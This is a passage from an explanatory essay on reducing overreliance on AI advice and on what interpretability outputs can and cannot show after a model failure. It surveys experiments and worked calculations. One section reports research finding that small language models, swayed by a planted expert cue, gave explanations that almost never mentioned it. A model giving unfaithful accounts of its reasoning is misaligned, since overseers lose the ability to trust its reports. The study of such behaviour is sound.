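Doctors often have to think of rival diagnoses themselves. The students in Sherbino's trial, published in 2014, had to remember their forcing strategies unprompted, so its null result provides little evidence about a record system that requires doctors to enter a second diagnosis before it accepts the first.

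*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* describes a more direct test of rival hypotheses, a randomised experiment in which advanced medical students worked through computer-based cases. Students given a list of possible diagnoses were more accurate than students without one only when the list contained the correct diagnosis. The checklist helped by supplying a missing idea, which is different from making people think harder about the ideas they already have.

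A compulsory second diagnosis could also lead a doctor away from a correct first one. In a 2003 study of diagnosis in gastroenterology, intuition did significantly better than reasoning from hypotheses to their predictions. *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) cites this as a warning against treating slow thinking as superior. An experienced doctor's first idea has a good chance of being right, so a rival added only because a form requires it will usually be wrong.

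The diagnostic time-out for asthma avoids much of this problem because it happens only after the treatment has failed. Treatment is less likely to fail if the patient has asthma than if the patient has something else, so it serves as a test, and its failure is evidence against asthma even before the doctor has thought of a rival diagnosis.

### Evidence on every option and no recommendation

In evaluative AI, the machine supplies the evidence on each option and the person decides which options to explore. Miller introduces the idea with two friends who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always gives an answer and then justifies it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and tells you what counts for and against it. Miller says current AI tools behave like Bluster, although only three of more than 100 people in one of his audiences preferred Bluster.

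Miller argues that recommendations make people fixate on one hypothesis and take away their control over which ones they examine. According to the research he cites, experts first use intuition to narrow the options to a few, then look for evidence on each. Good decision makers look for evidence against an option as well as for it. A tool that presents the case for one answer helps with little of this. Miller recommends evaluative AI for decisions that are fairly important and infrequent, where a person is accountable and has time. An investigation into a failed model fits that description well.

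Miller also notes that a doctor wants to explain a patient's symptoms, while conventional explainable AI explains why the tool produced its diagnosis. He thinks tools should help explain the symptoms. For the parcel engineer these are the same problem, because the symptom is the model's wrong output.

Miller's paper argues for the framework and doesn't test it. The first controlled comparison came from Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*. Their 302 online participants judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, based on six features such as age and location. The tool calculated a weight of evidence for each feature, which is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

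weight of evidence = log [ P(feature | price level) / P(feature | the other price levels) ].

A positive weight supports the price level, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero (a ratio of 1) does neither. Because the weights are logarithms, the weights of several features can be added, assuming the features are independent.

One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third, the evaluative AI group, saw evidence on all three price levels but no prediction. Le and colleagues counted people as relying on the prediction if their choice matched it, even in the two groups that didn't see it. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and what turns out to be true, so a lower score is better.

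| Measure | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence only | Evidence on all price levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Overreliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Underreliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Time to finish (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

People using evaluative AI had significantly better Brier scores than those using either alternative, and they took no longer. But the fall in overreliance seems to come entirely from hiding the prediction, since the two groups that saw no prediction had almost the same rate. Showing evidence on all three price levels limited the resulting damage to people's use of good predictions. In a second experiment with 95 participants, written explanations showed that people who saw evidence without knowing which price it supported often ignored it.

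### Why a second experiment found no gain

Kornowicz (2024) tested the idea in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* with 375 participants in Germany. They estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts about them. He compared five groups, including one with no AI.

| Group | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
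| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI (evidence behind buttons) | 0.230 | 52 |

The scores didn't differ significantly (p = .154), but the evaluative AI group had the worst average, close to the 0.25 a person would get by always answering 50%. Participants in this group had to click to see the evidence for and against, and 63% did so for every case. When describing how they had decided, 92% of people without AI mentioned at least one of the personal facts, compared with 55% of the evaluative AI group. Kornowicz suspects that people with AI help had handed over some of their thinking, which evaluative AI is meant to prevent.

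The two experiments' results on time are broadly consistent. Le and colleagues compared only groups that had evidence to read. Kornowicz's groups with evidence also took about as long as one another, and all were slower than people who had no evidence.

The income and house-price experiments disagree about accuracy, and several differences in design could explain why. The income question had only two answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other, and there were no further hypotheses to explore. According to Kornowicz, participants in the house-price experiment saw some of the evidence without asking for it, while his had to open it. His scores were also noisy, with only four cases per person. He had recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect, but the house-price gain was small. That would explain why he didn't detect a gain, but not why the evaluative AI group had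 the worst average.

The difference that probably matters most is how often the AI was wrong. The house-price model was wrong on half the houses because the researchers chose them that way, whereas the income model was right for 15 of the 20 people in the sample. With evaluative AI, people in the house-price experiment matched 20.6 points fewer wrong predictions than people who saw the recommendation, and 6.6 points fewer right ones. If the model is right on a share *r* of cases, the net gain in points is

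(1 − *r*) × 20.6 − *r* × 6.6.

When *r* is 0.5, as in the experiment, the gain is 7 points. When *r* is 0.75, as in the income experiment, the gain is 0.2 points, and above about 0.76 there is a loss. The calculation assumes that people would follow a better model at the same rates, which nobody has checked. It also makes evaluative AI look better than it should, because people who avoided a wrong prediction could still choose the other wrong price.

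The news-sorting experiment by Ma and colleagues fits this pattern. Evidence on every category reduced overreliance on the less accurate AI, but a plain recommendation worked better with the more accurate one. An engineer investigating a failure starts from a case the model got wrong, so this result isn't an argument against using evaluative AI there.

Two experiments from 2026 come close to evaluative AI but do not test it. Srinivasan and Thomason provided counter-explanations but kept the recommendation, and Ghosh and colleagues used what-if questions but offered no rival hypothesis to compare.

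The house-price experiment also showed a problem that a better display wouldn't fix. The tool calculates its evidence from the model's own estimates, so when those are wrong it can mislead people about every hypothesis at once. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the true price was high. In *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues describe a version for diagnosing skin cancer. They measured how well the underlying models classified images but did not test the tool with users.

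Participants in the house-price, income and tribe experiments could not collect new observations. They weighed the evidence that the researchers gave them, so the results don't show what happens when people are required to run a test. Suppose the engineer's tool displayed evidence for both "creased labels" and "dark photographs", but took all of it from the same heat maps. The evidence for creased labels would look stronger because the maps highlight the labels. The engineer would need to brighten some photographs to get evidence that doesn't depend on the maps.

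## What the interventions cost and when they pay

Brightening twenty photographs takes the parcel engineer a few minutes, and naming another cause takes less. Both are quick compared with weeks of retraining a model for the wrong reason. But a forcing function takes time whether the AI is right or wrong, and when the AI is right, it can also lead people to reject a good answer. Whether it is worth using depends on the size of these drawbacks and on how often the AI is wrong.

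### Time

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) measured how much longer people take when they answer before seeing an AI's advice. Crowd workers prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens, using each alien's symptoms and a list of rules connecting symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored 1, a medicine that fitted fewer of the symptoms scored 0.5, and any other scored 0. A simulated AI gave its advice either with the puzzle or after the person had answered, when they could still change their answer. Its recommendations scored 0.70 on average. In some conditions, a timer on the screen recommended 60 seconds per alien. In the first experiment, 159 participants worked both with and without the timer. In the second, 316 participants did one or the other.

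| Experiment | Seconds per puzzle (AI first / person first) | Score (AI first / person first) | Overreliance (AI first / person first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, no timer | 48 / 65 | 0.74 / 0.75 | 51% / 37% |
| First, timer | 39 / 56 | 0.72 / 0.75 | 56% / 42% |
| Second, no timer | 76 / 79 | 0.77 / 0.79 | 41% / 36% |
| Second, timer | 41 / 55 | 0.74 / 0.76 | 59% / 44% |

Overreliance, which here includes copying the AI when it recommended the second-best medicine, was lower in every row when people judged first. But the only significant drop Swaroop and colleagues report between these two displays is in the last row (p = .04). Scores barely changed. In three of the four rows, judging first added 14 to 17 seconds, between a third and nearly half of the usual time. With the timer in the second experiment, people who saw the advice at once earned about 1.08 points a minute, compared with about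 0.83 for those who judged first. A doctor with a full waiting room might reasonably prefer the quicker method, whereas an engineer with one failure to explain has no queue to get through.

In the second experiment, people without time pressure took about as long either way. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the puzzles were so unfamiliar that participants may have been thinking slowly throughout, so a forcing function would change less. In the first experiment, people who had worked with a timer kept up their speed after it was removed, so their results without the timer are harder to interpret.

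Timing data for the other remedies are incomplete. The implicit answers that Bo and colleagues tested took significantly longer than ordinary advice, while evaluative AI took no longer than other displays of evidence. Buçinca and colleagues did not report decision times for each of their 2021 designs, but sitting through the 30-second wait on all 13 questions would have taken a participant six and a half minutes, in a study that took 15 minutes on average. The experiments on writing contrary reasons did not involve an AI, so they can't show how much longer people take to decide when they must name a rival to an AI's answer before accepting it.

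### Effort and dislike

Participants in the meal experiment rated each design on five-point scales. Only complexity differed significantly between the forcing designs and the plain explanations.

| Rating (1 to 5) | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I found this task difficult" | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Would like to use it frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
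| Trusts the AI's suggestions | n/a | 3.91 | 3.72 |

Cognitive forcing is supposed to make people think harder, so it is odd that it did not change the difficulty rating. Either most participants did not put in much more effort, or a single question about difficulty is not sensitive enough to detect the extra effort.

When the AI was wrong, trust and preference were both negatively correlated with performance, while people who found the task difficult were more likely to choose the right ingredient. Buçinca and colleagues see a trade-off between how acceptable a design is and how well it works, and Ghosh and colleagues repeated this in 2026 as a general lesson about forcing functions. A simpler explanation is that people who trust the AI tend to follow it even when it is wrong, whatever the display. Ratings did not differ significantly among the three forcing designs, so the data can't show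 that people dislike stricter designs more.

Effort does not guarantee that people catch errors either. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked online participants which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person. In their second experiment, with 964 people, those with a low Need for Cognition learned more about exercise when they saw explanations without recommendations than when they saw both, so they must have processed the explanations. But they also overrelied more (p = .04 for each result). When the AI was wrong, its explanation was true but irrelevant, such as a remark about the intensity of running for a man who wanted to become more flexible. A person could think about the remark, learn from it, and still choose the wrong exercises.

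### Right answers lost and the break-even rule

Devil's advocates increased underreliance, and wary people reject a lot of good advice. In the experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason, doctors whose trust in the AI was low rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when they had first chosen a different one, compared with 40% at other times. A designer therefore must weigh the errors an intervention prevents against the correct advice it leads people to reject.

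On a yes-or-no question, anyone who rejects a wrong answer is right. With ten ingredients to choose from, a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose badly, so the calculation needs people's final accuracy, not just their acceptance rates. With *r* again the share of cases on which the AI is right, let *c* be people's final accuracy on those cases, and *q* their final accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. Then

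accuracy = *r·c* + (1 − *r*)·*q*.

If forcing raises *q* by Δ*q* and lowers *c* by Δ*c*, it improves accuracy only when

(1 − *r*)·Δ*q* > *r*·Δ*c*, or equivalently *r* < Δ*q* / (Δ*q* + Δ*c*).

In the meal experiment, forcing raised *q* for ingredient choice from 8% to 27%. Buçinca and colleagues do not report *c*, but it can be calculated from their overall scores. With plain explanations, the overall score of 56% must equal 0.75·*c* + 0.25 × 8%, so *c* was about 72%. The same calculation gives about 67% with forcing. The rise in *q* therefore added 0.25 × 19 = 4.75 points to the overall score and the fall in *c* removed 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 points, for a net gain of about one point.

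By splitting the net figure into a gain and a loss, we can estimate what would happen with a better or worse AI, as in the table for ingredient choice.

| AI right on | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of questions | 41% | 66% | 63% |
| 75% (as in the experiment) | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| 40% | 45% | 34% | 43% |

When the AI is right only 40% of the time, cognitive forcing beats plain explanations by about nine points instead of one, but people would do slightly better with no AI. On these figures, forcing is the best of the three options when the AI is right between about 45% and 79% of the time. Plain explanations work better above that range, and people do better alone below it.

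These limits are rough. Rounding in the published scores alone could put the upper limit anywhere from about 74% to 85%, and the sampling error is larger. The estimates also assume that people would treat a poor AI as they treated a fairly good one, although many would probably notice its mistakes and trust it less. The limits also depend on the measure used. For the complete two-part decision, *q* rose from 3% to 9% while *c* fell from about 46% to 41%. On that measure, forcing improves accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 56% of the time, and it lowered accuracy by two points in the experiment.

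Accuracy also treats both kinds of error as equally bad and time as free. Let *W* be the cost of ending up with a wrong answer when the AI is wrong, *R* the cost of losing a right one, and *T* the cost of the extra time. Forcing then pays when

(1 − *r*)·Δ*q·W* > *r*·Δ*c·R* + *T*.

Suppose accepting a wrong cause leads to 80 hours of retraining for the parcel engineer, rejecting the right one leads to 10 hours of further investigation, and the forced step takes half an hour. If the tool's explanations are right 75% of the time and the meal figures apply, forcing saves an average of 3.8 hours per failure and adds about 0.9 hours of work. If a clerk uses the same tool to sort parcels and can correct either mistake in a minute, forcing saves 0.6 seconds per parcel, less than it takes to click a button. The hours and minutes are invented, and the meal figures may not apply to engineers, but the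 comparison shows why the same design can suit an investigation and be useless on a sorting line.

### Who benefits

Buçinca and colleagues split their 2021 participants in half by Need for Cognition and analysed each half separately. The table covers the questions the AI got wrong.

| Result | High scorers: plain / forcing | Low scorers: plain / forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed | 8% / 29% | 9% / 26% |
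| Both choices right | 2% / 11% | 3% / 6% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | 77% / 57% | 50% / 37% |

Forcing helped both high and low scorers find the right ingredient, but only high scorers made significantly better complete decisions. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing functions could therefore widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking hard and people who don't. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other doesn't establish that the gains differ. Complete decisions improved by nine points for high scorers and three for low scorers, and by a rough calculation that six-point difference is only about one and a half times its standard error.

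Low scorers with plain explanations accepted the AI's wrong ingredient less often than high scorers, but they were no better at finding the right one. They chose a different wrong ingredient 38% of the time, compared with 16% for high scorers. For ingredient choice, the break-even rule gives an AI accuracy limit of about 83% for high scorers and 71% for low scorers. The AI was right 75% of the time, between the two limits, so forcing slightly raised the overall scores of high scorers and slightly lowered those of low scorers, though neither change was significant.

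High scorers also trusted the forcing designs less than the plain ones (3.56 against 3.89), preferred them less (3.44 against 3.75), and rated them as more complex. Low scorers' ratings did not differ significantly between the two. Buçinca and colleagues suggest giving stricter interventions to low scorers, who might benefit more from them and still accept them.

Need for Cognition doesn't predict overreliance on every task. Swaroop and colleagues found only a marginal link in the alien puzzles (p = .10 without the timer), and think that a game-like task may motivate even people who usually avoid hard thinking. They also measured the trait with only four questions.

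The 2024 exercise experiments gave a clearer result on showing the AI's answer on request. Among the 142 people whose choices the researchers used to design the later tests, low scorers clicked to see the AI's suggestion 21% of the time and high scorers 52%. Most low scorers therefore effectively had no AI, which prevented overreliance but also kept them from seeing its correct answers.

### Answering by rote

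People who meet the same prompt every day may learn to answer it without thinking, which psychologists call habituation. None of the experiments described so far followed people long enough to measure this. People who judged first in the second alien experiment met the forcing step about 15 to 22 times in a 20-minute session. An engineer who files one failure report a week would reach that number within five months, and might fill in the rival-hypotheses box for years.

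The indirect evidence, such as physicians' alert fatigue and the weaker effect of counter-explanations that always appeared, is discouraging. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, a 2023 paper, raises a related concern about the experiments, that a long series of similar tasks may itself make people overrely. It compared one long session of classifying people's professions with several short ones. If monotony does cause overreliance, it may account for some of the overreliance that forcing functions have reduced in the laboratory, and an engineer who sees one failure a week would have less of it.

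If people get used to the forcing step and start answering carelessly, it will probably prevent fewer wrong answers and lose fewer right ones. If both effects shrink in proportion, the break-even point, Δ*q* / (Δ*q* + Δ*c*), stays the same. The net gain shrinks, but people still spend time on the step.

### Forcing only some of the time

The break-even rule applies to any group of cases, so a designer could use forcing only where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of its high-confidence cases and 55% of its low-confidence cases, with equal numbers of each. With the meal figures, forcing lowers people's accuracy by 3.8 points on the high-confidence cases and raises it by 5.8 points on the low-confidence ones. Forcing on every case raises overall accuracy by one point, while forcing only on the low-confidence cases raises it by 2.9 points and halves the interruptions.

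Swaroop and colleagues found a similar pattern in a post hoc, exploratory analysis. They split participants by how often they overrelied, and looked at those who worked under time pressure and saw a random mixture of displays. Among those who overrelied more, judging before seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%, but on easy puzzles it only took longer. People who overrelied less were usually faster when they saw the AI's answer at once, and about as accurate. The comparison included only about 23 overreliers. The habit seems to be stable, since how much people overrelied in the first half of a session predicted how much they did in the second.

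The 2024 exercise experiments tested an adaptive scheme on new participants. For each question, a program chose between no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, and help on request. It used a form of reinforcement learning to learn which option worked best in each situation, based on results from the 142 earlier participants, who had received randomly chosen kinds of help. The situations differed in the person's Need for Cognition and knowledge, the principle that decided the question, and whether the AI was right.

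When the program chose people's help to maximise accuracy, they did better than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. This held in both experiments and at both levels of Need for Cognition. In the first experiment, with 316 participants, people high in Need for Cognition answered 75% of questions correctly with the program's help, compared with 71% for the AI alone and 59% for people working unaided.

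The researchers told the program whether the AI's recommendation was right, an advantage that Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The program mostly learned to withhold help when the AI was wrong and to show the recommendation when it was right, so its success is little evidence that making people think helps. A real tool would have to estimate when it is wrong. This seems possible to some extent. In a study that Swaroop and colleagues describe, Noti and Chen used earlier data to predict when the AI was more likely than the person to be right, and showing advice only in those cases improved people's predictions of reoffending.

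Showing people the AI's confidence estimate is a less demanding option. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several supports added to ordinary AI advice. Showing the AI's confidence brought people's reliance significantly closer to the AI's actual accuracy. Reflective questions led people to question the AI's reasoning, but people still tended to follow its advice when it was wrong.

Srinivasan and Thomason's results suggest that an adaptive scheme needs more than one remedy. Their forced pauses reduced overreliance but not underreliance. Doctors and lay people with low trust rejected fewer right answers under a nearly opposite remedy, in which the AI gave reasons supporting its recommendation.

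Selective forcing can also change how people treat the remaining cases. In the second alien experiment, some people received a random mixture of no advice, immediate advice and advice after their own answer. Without the timer, they overrelied on immediate advice more than people who always received it (p = .001). Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect, because people rely more on help they get less often. An engineer who has to name a rival hypothesis only when the tool is unsure might similarly take a missing box as a sign that the explanation is sound.

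A later paper, *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025), reports exploratory evidence that people learn different strategies depending on the kind of help they saw earlier. Classifying people once and then changing the help they get may therefore change the habits the classification was based on.

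## Interpretability outputs after a failure and the rivals they leave open

The parcel engineer had only heat maps and a one-line summary. Someone investigating a language model may have several other kinds of interpretability output, meaning anything a tool reports about a model's internal workings. Suppose a shop's customer-support model starts refusing valid refunds. The monitoring tool shows that a feature labelled "fraud" is active when the model refuses, so the engineer on duty concludes that the model now mistakes honest customers for fraudsters. That may be right, but the refusals could also come from last week's edit to the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation). The company also runs two versions of the model, so its servers could be sending refund requests to the wrong one.

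The engineer needs a faithful explanation, one that describes what actually caused the refusals. Each kind of output measures something narrower than that.

| Output | What it measures | A rival it can't exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | How much each part of the input contributed to the answer, by one method's calculation | A cause outside the scored text, such as the wrong model version |
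| Feature with a text label | Whether a unit in a stand-in network is active | The unit is active on all refund requests, including those the model grants |
| Ablation or activation patching | How much the answer changes when someone alters an internal component | The new prompt causes the refusals, and the component only passes its effect on |
| Circuit diagram | Which internal connections score highest under the chosen settings | A different set of connections does the work |
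| Written summary | What a language model finds likely to follow from the text it has | Any of the above |

### Attributions and labelled features

An input attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output, as the parcel engineer's heat maps did for photographs. On a customer's message, it might highlight "charged twice". If the tool scores only the customer's message, the changed prompt can't appear in the results, and no attribution would show that the request had gone to the wrong model. The highlight also doesn't explain why those words affected the output.

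*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeats Leavitt and Morcos's criticism that heat maps help researchers build intuitions but often come with no claim that a test could refute. "The model looks at the label" fits almost any result until someone adds a prediction, such as that covering the label will change the answer. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that a convincing map can be independent of the model or its data, so researchers now recommend repeating the method on a model with random weights. If the map looks the same, its likelihood ratio is 1 for any two hypotheses about what the real model has learned.

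Labelled features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the activity inside one layer of a language model. It uses many more features than the layer has dimensions, but only a few may be active at once. Single neurons tend to fire for unrelated things, and researchers hope the features will be easier to name. Another language model then reads passages that activate a feature and writes a label for it. An active "fraud" feature therefore means that the autoencoder, which only approximates the support model, has activated a feature that tended to respond to passages about fraud in some other collection of texts. The support model may not use that feature when it refuses.

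The labels and the features are both less reliable than they look. Heap and colleagues found that automated scoring rates the features of randomly initialised models about as highly as those of trained ones. Autoencoders trained from different random seeds learn different features from the same model. A feature can also fail to activate on cases its label should cover because another feature has absorbed them, so the engineer couldn't treat an inactive "fraud" feature as proof that fraud had nothing to do with the refusals.

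Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether a sentence's features survive rewording. They compared the 20 most active features before and after, and measured overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. When one word was replaced with a synonym, the average overlap for a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 was 0.37, or about 11 of the 20 features. The best of the nine stand-in networks they tested kept about 18. When a language model rewrote the whole sentence, the nine kept between about 5 and 14. In one example, rewording a sentence about cultivating a pathogen replaced its features with ones about workplace culture, so a reviewer who relied on the features would approve a request they should have blocked.

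They also proved limits on the mismatch between stand-in and model. They ran reworded versions of a sentence through the model, enclosed the resulting activity at each layer in a continuous region, and used a verification program to find a number δ such that, everywhere in the region and for every coordinate,

|model's activity − stand-in's reconstruction| ≤ δ.

A search for bad cases inside the region gives a lower bound on the worst mismatch, and the proof gives an upper bound. In GPT-2, both bounds rose in the later layers. Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder with the proof in mind lowered the upper bound by about 90%, but the program could still guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would survive every rewording.

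Some of this instability comes from the model itself. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word after 21% of the one-word swaps, and a faithful tool should register such changes. The guarantees also hold for only one layer at a time. A small δ shows that the reconstruction is close, but not that "fraud" is a good name for a feature or that the feature led to the refusals.

### Interventions, circuits and written accounts

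Ablation and activation patching test a model by changing its internal activity. Ablation switches a component off or sets its activity to its average, while patching replaces that activity with activity recorded on another input. If the output changes, the component can affect the output, which heat maps and labels do not establish. The component may still not carry the information the engineer attributes to it.

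In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's margin for the right option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Yavuz then gave the selected neurons the values they take on other capital questions, and the margin hardly moved. Their activity was nearly the same on every question, so zeroing them removed something the model needs to answer, with no sign that it was knowledge about any particular capital. From the zeroing test alone, many researchers would conclude that the 12 neurons hold facts about capitals.

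Zeroing the "fraud" feature could stop the refusals for an equally uninformative reason. A better test would set the feature to its value on refund requests that the model grants. If the refusals continue, the feature's activity doesn't explain why the model refuses some requests and grants others.

The measure of success can also mislead. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. Researchers patch components and record how much the probability of the answer "urgent" rises. When auditors instead measure the difference between the model's scores for "urgent" and "non urgent", several components turn out to have no effect or the opposite effect. Suppose a patch raises the probability of both answers from 30% to 40%, at the expense of unrelated words. The probability of "urgent"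 rises by a third, but the model's preference between the two answers doesn't change.

A circuit diagram shows the components and connections that a search program has identified as responsible for a model's behaviour. The program scores each connection and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so the diagram depends on the program's settings as well as on the model. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much the settings affect the result for GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings, all from published tools, and 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act, such as that the behaviour arises from many components in the early layers.

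These circuits led to different statements in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement (41.1%) placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) placed it in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Some of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, but when size was held fixed and left out of the statement, the stated layers still differed in 27.1% of pairs. The circuits agreed with one another more than random circuits of the same size did, so the programs do detect something. Mahale studied one small model on one task and makes no claim about larger models.

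Although a written summary is the easiest output to read, it is also the hardest to use as evidence. A summary that a separate language model writes from other outputs can contain no more evidence than they do. An engineer can also ask the support model why it refused. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested such explanations by planting a cause for the models' answers. Before each multiple-choice question, small language models read a sentence naming one of the wrong options as an expert's choice. This made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert in under 2% of their explanations, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

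These were short explanations from small models, and the length limit cut some off just before they would have mentioned the expert. Even so, the explanations almost never mentioned the cause of most of the changed answers. The support model's explanation that a request "shows signs of fraud" might well be the same if the new system prompt had caused its response.

### Why a plausible story survives

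Correlated features are one reason an interpretability output can leave rival explanations open. Lee and colleagues give the example of a translation model that must choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor". Suppose that every man in its training data is a doctor and every doctor is a man. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could stand for "doctor" or for "male", and no example from that data can show which. If it stands for "doctor", the model is choosing gender by profession, which is a bias, whereas if it stands for "male", the model is only using the gender given in the sentence. To find out, a researcher needs an example in which only one of the two is present, such as a man who isn't a doctor.

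In refund requests, both honest customers and people reporting fraud complain about unknown charges and mention their banks. If the passages that produced the label were mostly fraud reports, whoever wrote it could not tell "fraud" from "disputed payment". A refund request for shoes that didn't fit would separate the two, because it involves no fraud.

A second reason is that an intervention can work by a route the model doesn't normally use, as Makelov and colleagues demonstrated in 2024. A toy version shows how. Take two numbers inside the support model, *x* and *y*. *x* is 1 for messages about fraud and −1 for other messages, but nothing later in the model uses it. *y* can trigger a refusal when it is above 0, but in normal operation it is always 0, and the real refusals come from elsewhere. An honest message is therefore at (−1, 0) and a fraudulent one at (1, 0).

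The engineer now patches along the diagonal, a direction that mixes *x* and *y* equally, and copies the fraudulent message's position on that line into the honest message. The two messages differ by 2 along *x*. Projecting that difference onto the diagonal gives a step of 1 along each axis, so the honest message moves to (0, 1). The model refuses because *y* is above 0. The engineer seems to have found the direction by which fraud controls refusals, although *x* has no effect and *y* never changes in normal use. Patching *x* alone would have exposed the error, because the model's response would have stayed the same.

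Ablation can also err in the other direction. In the Hydra effect, later layers compensate for the removal of a component, so a component the model relies on can seem unimportant. If the refusals continue without the "fraud" feature, that is some evidence that the feature didn't contribute to them, but weaker evidence than it seems.

Several circuits can also fit the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two internal components, P and Q, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. The network gives the right output every time with P alone, Q alone or both switched on. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't narrow these to one, because P alone and Q alone are equally small.

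Forcing one component at a time shows that the mechanism includes both P and Q. If a researcher sets P to 1 while the input is 0, the full network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only Q predicts 0. Setting Q to 1 rules out the circuit containing only P in the same way. An engineer who disabled P, believing it was the whole mechanism, would see the behaviour continue through Q.

Yavuz found something similar in trained models answering questions that need an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Copying the activity of 12 neurons from the simpler question about the country made the models prefer "France" to "Paris". It had the same kind of effect on 28 of the 32 question-and-model pairs tested, while copying random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron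 in common were each enough to change the model's preference. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its answer, though Yavuz noticed that pattern only after looking at the data.

How much this matters for a repair depends on whether the alternative circuits do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, searches using different inputs found circuits with different parts but interchangeable functions. Mahale changed the settings instead of the inputs and found circuits whose functions were almost unrelated (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 means no more agreement than chance). The studies used different models and varied different things, so both could be right. If the circuits are interchangeable, an engineer can trust a description of what the circuit does but can't assume that disabling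 the listed parts will stop the behavior. If they aren't, the description may be wrong too.

### What would count as evidence

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten papers in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by its internal parts. They looked for identification assumptions, the conditions under which a result supports a causal claim. For activation patching, the chosen components must account for every causal route, the patch must not open a dormant one, and the measure must capture the behaviour in question. None of the papers had a section setting out its assumptions; six discussed them in part and four not at all. Eight relied wholly or partly on a measure of success, such as how well a circuit reproduces a behaviour, without separating it from the assumptions needed to treat it as evidence of a cause.

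Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand and one person coded them, so the audit can't show how common the omission is. They also report that none of 30 papers in a larger audit had such a section, but this adds little because the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, where a section of the main text wouldn't appear. The argument doesn't depend on the counts, because an experiment that shows what changed after an intervention leaves open why the change should point to one mechanism over another.

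Lan and colleagues want the field to develop shared auditing guidelines, and they start from a case in which two peer-reviewed papers reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper later found both partly right. Their draft list of red flags would be useful to anyone who receives an interpretability output:

- The evidence consists of pictures or hand-picked cases, with no attempt to falsify the claim.
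- People's subjective ratings are the main check on the explanation.
- Changes outside the supposed circuit alter the behaviour about as much as changes inside it.
- The researchers ignore or misread the standard benchmarks.

If switching off unrelated features also stops the refusals, for example, the third flag applies and the effect isn't specific to "fraud". Lan and colleagues have proposed a website where researchers would debate and revise such rules, but haven't yet tested it. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

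Lee and colleagues ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and judge that none of the four families of methods they rate meets all three standards. They rate sparse autoencoders as failing on reproducibility and as "maybe" on the other two. A claim about the refunds would meet the predictive standard if the engineer could use it to predict which requests the model will refuse.

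Eftekharizadeh offers the most specific rule, which is to compare every intervention with a control that goes through the same procedure but lacks the thing under test:

specificity = effect of the intervention − effect of the matched control.

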